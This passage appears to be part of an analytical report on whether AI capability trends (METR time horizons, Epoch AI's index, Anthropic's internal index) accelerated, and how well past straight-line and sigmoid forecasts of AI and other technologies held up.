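| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a single straight line already means exponential growth in hours of human work. An exponential curve on that scale means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

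A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves on prediction instead. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later points, then added one observation and repeated. The main score was the root mean square error for models released within six months of the last fitted point.

This test is harder to pass because, even when a break is real, a line that includes it can predict worse than a straight line until there are enough later points to estimate the new slope. Suppose that half-yearly scores are 100, 104, 108, 112, 119.5 and 127, so the pace nearly doubles after the fourth. A straight line fitted to the first five scores predicts 122.8 for the sixth, 4.2 points too low. A line with a break at the fourth score predicts the sixth exactly. But if noise raises the fifth score by 2 points, the line with the break predicts 131, 4 points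 too high, while the straight line predicts 124.4, only 2.6 points too low.

In data from 2023 onward, Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of the four measures (ECI, time horizons and mathematics) accelerated rather than following a single line. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On each individual measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. In March 2025, METR had compared fewer curves and found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola.

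Epoch AI repeated the comparison on four versions of the data, because the choice of models can create a bend. One version used only record-setters, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score available each day, so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether a different curve would fit best, though it calls this an approximate check and not a formal test.

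The success of the reasoning split counts for somewhat less because the categories were chosen with hindsight. It was well known by 2026 that reasoning models had done well, and testing the constants on later data doesn't correct for that. Developers also scaled up reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, so the split shows that something changed around then but can't separate the two causes.

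WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's format may matter, because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. It is therefore quite possible that the analysis missed an acceleration, so this result is weak evidence against a general one.

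### How METR's task suite changed the bend

In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times, in days, before and after the revision.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
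| All, from 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The estimated growth rate since 2023 rose by 26% without any new model. The new doubling time is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR notes that this interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, whereas most tasks were the same in both suites. METR thinks the added tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend.

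The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the start of the line did not move. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. These changes lower the middle of the series and raise its end, which bends the line upward even though the overall slope hardly moves.

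GPT-3's horizon is 0.15 minutes in both versions, but the original GPT-4's falls from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's rises from 289 to 320. On the old figures, the horizon doubled every 197 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 172 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, a speed-up of 15%. On the new figures, the doubling times are 225 and 151 days, a speed-up of 48%. The larger speed-up may still be right, since the corrected tasks may well be better, as METR believes. But readers have reason to be wary of any bend of this size unless the same tasks were used to measure both sides of it.

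The starting model also makes a large difference over short periods. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 210 historically. The 2024 figure matches the growth from GPT-4's November 2023 version, which had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, to o1 in December 2024, which had one of 39 minutes. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024 with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, gives 112 days. GPT-4 is the better starting point because Claude 3 Opus had not set a record, but switching between them changes the estimate by about 40%, even though their horizons differ by only about two minutes.

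Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 3.6 months (about 110 days) on the suites that METR extended in November 2026. That is faster than the January estimate for models from 2023 onward but slower than the one for models from 2024 onward, so it does not by itself show that the growth of time horizons sped up again in 2026.

### Anthropic's index since October 2025

A second dated break appears in data from Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company had not released.

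Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. For well-specified tasks overall, METR settled on a speed-up of about two and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

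The period before October 2025 was already the fast stretch that followed the 2024 break. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025, close to the 15.5 that Epoch AI found for all developers after April 2024. If points are the same size on both indexes, the pace rose from 8 to 15 to 29 points a year in under three years.

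Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Alternatively, METR suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the broader comparison misleading.

It is also unclear whether the change was a one-time jump, a faster pace, or both. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new tier of models above Opus, during this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that adding the latest one raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also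 fit the data well.

The forecast for the following year depends heavily on whether the slope changed, the index jumped once, or both. Suppose the index gained 29 points in one year after previously gaining 15 a year. If only the slope changed, it will gain another 29. If the slope rose 1.63-fold and a one-time jump supplied the rest, it will gain about 24. If the whole excess was a jump, it will gain 15. The first two cases are hard to tell apart on a chart with a dozen models.

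Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role when the speed-up began in late 2025.

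Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much research labour would have to grow to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so to double the total pace through algorithms alone, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to grow four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

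The two numbers agree well, but both are uncertain. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, the same speed-up would need only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. People's reports of their own productivity are also unreliable. The agreement makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that AI caused the bend.

### Measurement artefact or real acceleration?

Uneven task difficulty may have affected when the trend on METR's chart appeared to bend, but it can't explain why the faster growth continued. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so horizons should rise easily through that range. On METR's old suite, they rose from 9 minutes in November 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, just as the trend appeared to bend. If this easy range explained the faster growth, growth should have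 slowed again after 30 minutes. Instead, on the new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days.

Errors in METR's human task times also can't cause a bend in ECI or the mathematics index, because neither uses those times. The agreement among the three is still weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they cover many of the same models and ECI also draws on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

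All three also assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve. If that curve were wrong in the same way for each, it could create the same false bend in all of them. WeirdML has a short history, but Epoch AI fitted a logistic curve to it as well and found no bend, so the assumption doesn't automatically produce an acceleration.

A real but narrow acceleration best explains the evidence. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Models seem to lag on work that is harder to check. For METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would need to repeat these tests over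 time to show how fast models are improving at such work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would shift the line on a semi-log plot without changing its slope, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but the slower growth suggests that the slope on METR's chart may not carry over to everyday research.

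Pretraining loss avoids the problem of spacing benchmarks on a scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan followed with Anthropic's in December. However, developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins, so even a perfectly smooth loss curve through 2024 would be compatible with a real acceleration from reasoning models.

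## How forecasts from straight lines turned out

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola that fitted almost 2,000 years of population estimates, but its figure for 2020 was several times too high. One famous failure is weak evidence of how well extrapolation usually works, since people rarely remember the forecasts that came true. A fairer test takes many trends and measures how far each extrapolation missed.

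### Hindcasts for other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues used hindcasting to test forecasts of the costs of 62 technologies. They treated an earlier year as the present, fitted a rule to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. They repeated this from other starting years, which gave them many forecasts they could check without waiting for new data.

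"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six rules for forecasting the cost of technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. Under a generalized Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, which gives a straight line on a semi-log plot. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production tended to grow exponentially, which makes a power law in production an exponential in time. The two forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing at its old rate.

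The errors grew at an increasing rate as the forecasts got longer. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each additional year.

Farmer and François Lafond explained this kind of growth in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant rate plus a random shock. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and the forecaster estimates the rate from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is, in the simplest version,

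σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the variance of τ future shocks. The second is the variance of the estimated rate, σ²/m, multiplied by τ² because the forecaster multiplies the rate by τ years. The table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of σ.

| Years ahead | Rate known exactly | Rate estimated from five yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
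| 20 | 4.5 | 10 |

With shocks of about 10% a year, a typical forecast misses by a factor of 1.7 after ten years and 2.7 after twenty. Real errors were larger than this calculation implies because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wide a forecast's margin of error should be. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so their results may be too favourable for a forecaster who doesn't yet know whether a technology will keep improving.

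Random-walk forecasts start from the latest observation rather than from a line fitted to all the data. If the newest value is twice the fitted line's value for that date, extending the line implies the excess will disappear, while a random walk implies it will last.

### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended a curve much further than most of these hindcasts did, but under far better conditions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using partial results. The final loss, measured on internal code not in the training data, closely matched the prediction.

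OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the success rate, as Krajewski and colleagues later did. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

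OpenAI controlled the model design, the training method and the amount of compute, so the main remaining risk was that the trend would break at a scale the company had never tried. It did not break over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. This is strong evidence that a loss curve can support a long extrapolation, although companies are more likely to publish predictions that worked than ones that failed. Forecasts of what the leading models will be able to do at a future date lack these controls, because they also depend on what companies invent and how much they spend.

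### A sigmoid with a low ceiling

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time-horizon data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve:

h = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

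Here h is the time horizon, C is the ceiling and k sets how fast the curve rises. The inflection point, t₀, is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and its monthly gains start to shrink. Their fit put it at June 6, 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This large difference depends mostly on the newest models. A curve that overestimates GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 20% misses by 27 minutes, which adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors. Overestimating GPT-3's 0.15-minute horizon tenfold adds less than 2, so the 20% miss counts about 400 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss would count more, by a factor of about 160.

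A good raw-scale fit is almost no evidence that a curve describes the years before 2024, because every horizon was then under ten minutes and any curve that stays close to zero will fit well. A raw-scale fit also assumes that errors are the same size in minutes for every model, but METR's margins run to many hours for recent models.

The comparison also favours the sigmoid because Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted it by minimizing the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its curve by minimizing the squared error in the logarithm of minutes. The three researchers acknowledge that comparing the two curves by squared error in minutes is unfair, and that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it.

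METR rejects a sigmoid for a different reason. It sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one the data cannot determine the ceiling. Long before its inflection at t₀, a sigmoid with ceiling C is almost equal to the exponential C e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling C and moving t₀ later by one doubling time gives a second sigmoid with the same early exponential. When the horizon has reached about 5% of the lower ceiling, the two sigmoids still differ by only 2%.

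The June 2025 inflection does imply a ceiling, however. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at twice that, a little over three hours.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite, about 40% above the ceiling. That model was not among the 15. Later in February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was also well above the ceiling.

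Ge, Bastani and Bastani also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the time horizon depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. The fit put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. But Kinniment and colleagues found that growth was still rapid and exponential in November.

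Their theorem is about products of sigmoids. A plain product of sigmoids can explain a line that gradually bends down on METR's chart, but not the acceleration in 2024. The logarithm of a sigmoid rises in a straight line at first and then flattens. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so its slope can only fall over time. The version they fitted avoids this limitation by giving reasoning models a separate boost.

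They wrote that they meant only to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Results soon exceeded their low ceiling, but they were right about the fragility. METR's straight line was also wrong, in the opposite direction.

### What followed METR's seven-month trend

When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* came out in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later task suite. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from that model's release, it would have reached 2.4 hours when Opus 4.5 came out that November and 3.1 hours when Opus 4.6 came out the following February. METR estimated about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, so the seven-month line was too low by a factor of two after nine months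 and almost four after less than a year.

METR had given a much wider range, of one to four doublings a year. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that range meant a time horizon of 1.9 to 14 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The actual pace was about 3.8 doublings a year, just inside the range. METR had also warned that recent data might be a better guide than the years before 2024. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models brought forward its forecast for month-long tasks by about two and a half years. The information for a better forecast was therefore available, but it rested on few models, and many people repeated only the seven-month doubling time.

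METR expected AI agents to handle many week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend continued, or between March 2027 and March 2029. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon grows to a 40-hour working week in about six months, so AI would have passed 40 hours on tasks like METR's around August 2026.

Some forecasts of faster growth failed too. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and models reached eight hours about six months late. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, had doubling times getting steadily shorter. In a reply to tdo, Aaron Staley pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August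 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, while the best score was about 75%. In the summer of 2025, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the straight line was the more accurate forecast.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

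Those numbers depend heavily on the slope. From Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 18 hours at the end of 2026. Two weeks after the prediction, METR (2026) published revised doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which give 41 and 112 hours from the same starting point. Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but covered only a small part of this range.

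Opus 4.6 followed in February, and on March 5 Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on software tasks like those METR uses.

The 12-hour estimate alone could not have justified so large a revision. Extending the seven-month trend from Opus 4.5 gives 6.2 hours for February, which is within the estimate's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra based the revision partly on results for individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

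Starting from the newest model, as Farmer and Lafond's method does, raises the forecast even with the slow slope. With a seven-month doubling time, 12 hours in February becomes 35 hours in December, about twice the forecast that starts from Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 95 hours, close to Cotra's revised guess.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful at this length. In the post, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares many long software projects to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is a hundred short tasks. If AI agents can divide such projects among themselves, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. The horizon in hours would then grow faster than exponentially, although Cotra expects that dividing the work will not fully succeed.

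METR's seven-month line and Cotra's first forecast were both too low for the same reason, so they aren't independent failures of extrapolation. Both gave substantial weight to the years before 2024, when progress was slower. Epoch AI also found this acceleration in its own index.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Ramez Naam objected that forecasts from METR's chart are far too high for real work, using horizons at 80% success. Others had extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate that the best model's 80% horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

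Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. The ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier are for matched models. The benchmark horizon is also an estimate converted from index scores. Measuring a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success directly would require many tasks longer than a day, and METR's suite at the time had none over 30 hours. Naam's ratios therefore include any error in that conversion, as well as the difference between benchmarks and real work.

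OpenAI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that its staff delegated to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without help. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 2.8 hours for tasks of two to four hours and 5.7 hours for tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula, odds = (h/t)^β, then gives an approximate horizon h for each group, using the midpoint as t and the share completed to calculate the odds.

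| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the formula | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam is right about the level. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. OpenAI's agents reached a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October, whereas METR had estimated about 12 hours for a public model eight months earlier.

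The trend is less clear. The last row of the table fits the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon in the row above grew faster than METR's old seven-month trend. The two rows differ because β fell from 1.0 to 0.66, which means that success came to depend less on task length. Holding β at its average for both months makes both horizons grow fourfold, doubling every 3.5 months. The 80% horizon is also an extrapolation, because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Two success rates at each date are not enough to determine how fast it grew.

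Staff also changed which tasks they delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI, choosing these tasks better could explain part of the improvement. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Anthropic's internal measure rose much faster. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because of that definition, and because Claude supplied some of the ratings, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. But it is some evidence that rapid progress isn't limited to benchmarks.

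One would expect this difference in level from how METR designs its tasks, which have clear success criteria and don't depend on earlier conversations or familiarity with a company's code. METR says that a two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the project might finish it much sooner, so the same work can count as two hours on METR's scale and far less on an employer's. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

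In an addendum, Naam addresses the objection that some tasks are impossible. Such tasks could widen the gap, especially at 80%. If one delegated task in ten cannot succeed, perhaps because the idea behind it is wrong, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That doubles the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. With β at 0.66, the 80% horizon falls to just over a third of its length, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a third. METR's tasks include fewer hopeless research ideas, so a low workplace figure is partly due to the tasks rather than the agent's ability.

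If AI's horizons were shorter in the workplace than on the benchmark by a constant factor, the chart would still show the right trend for workplace tasks, but its dates would be too early. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay the forecast by almost three years if horizons double every seven months, or by a year and a half if they double every 3.6 months. METR similarly calculated in March 2025 that a tenfold error in its horizons would shift arrival dates by only about two years.

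A growing gap would also make the trend wrong for workplaces. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every year, workplace horizons double every 5.1 months, close to the five months in the table for 50% success. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would complete half of its 40-hour research tasks in about July 2028, almost two years later than on METR's tasks, but that forecast extends a line through just two points.
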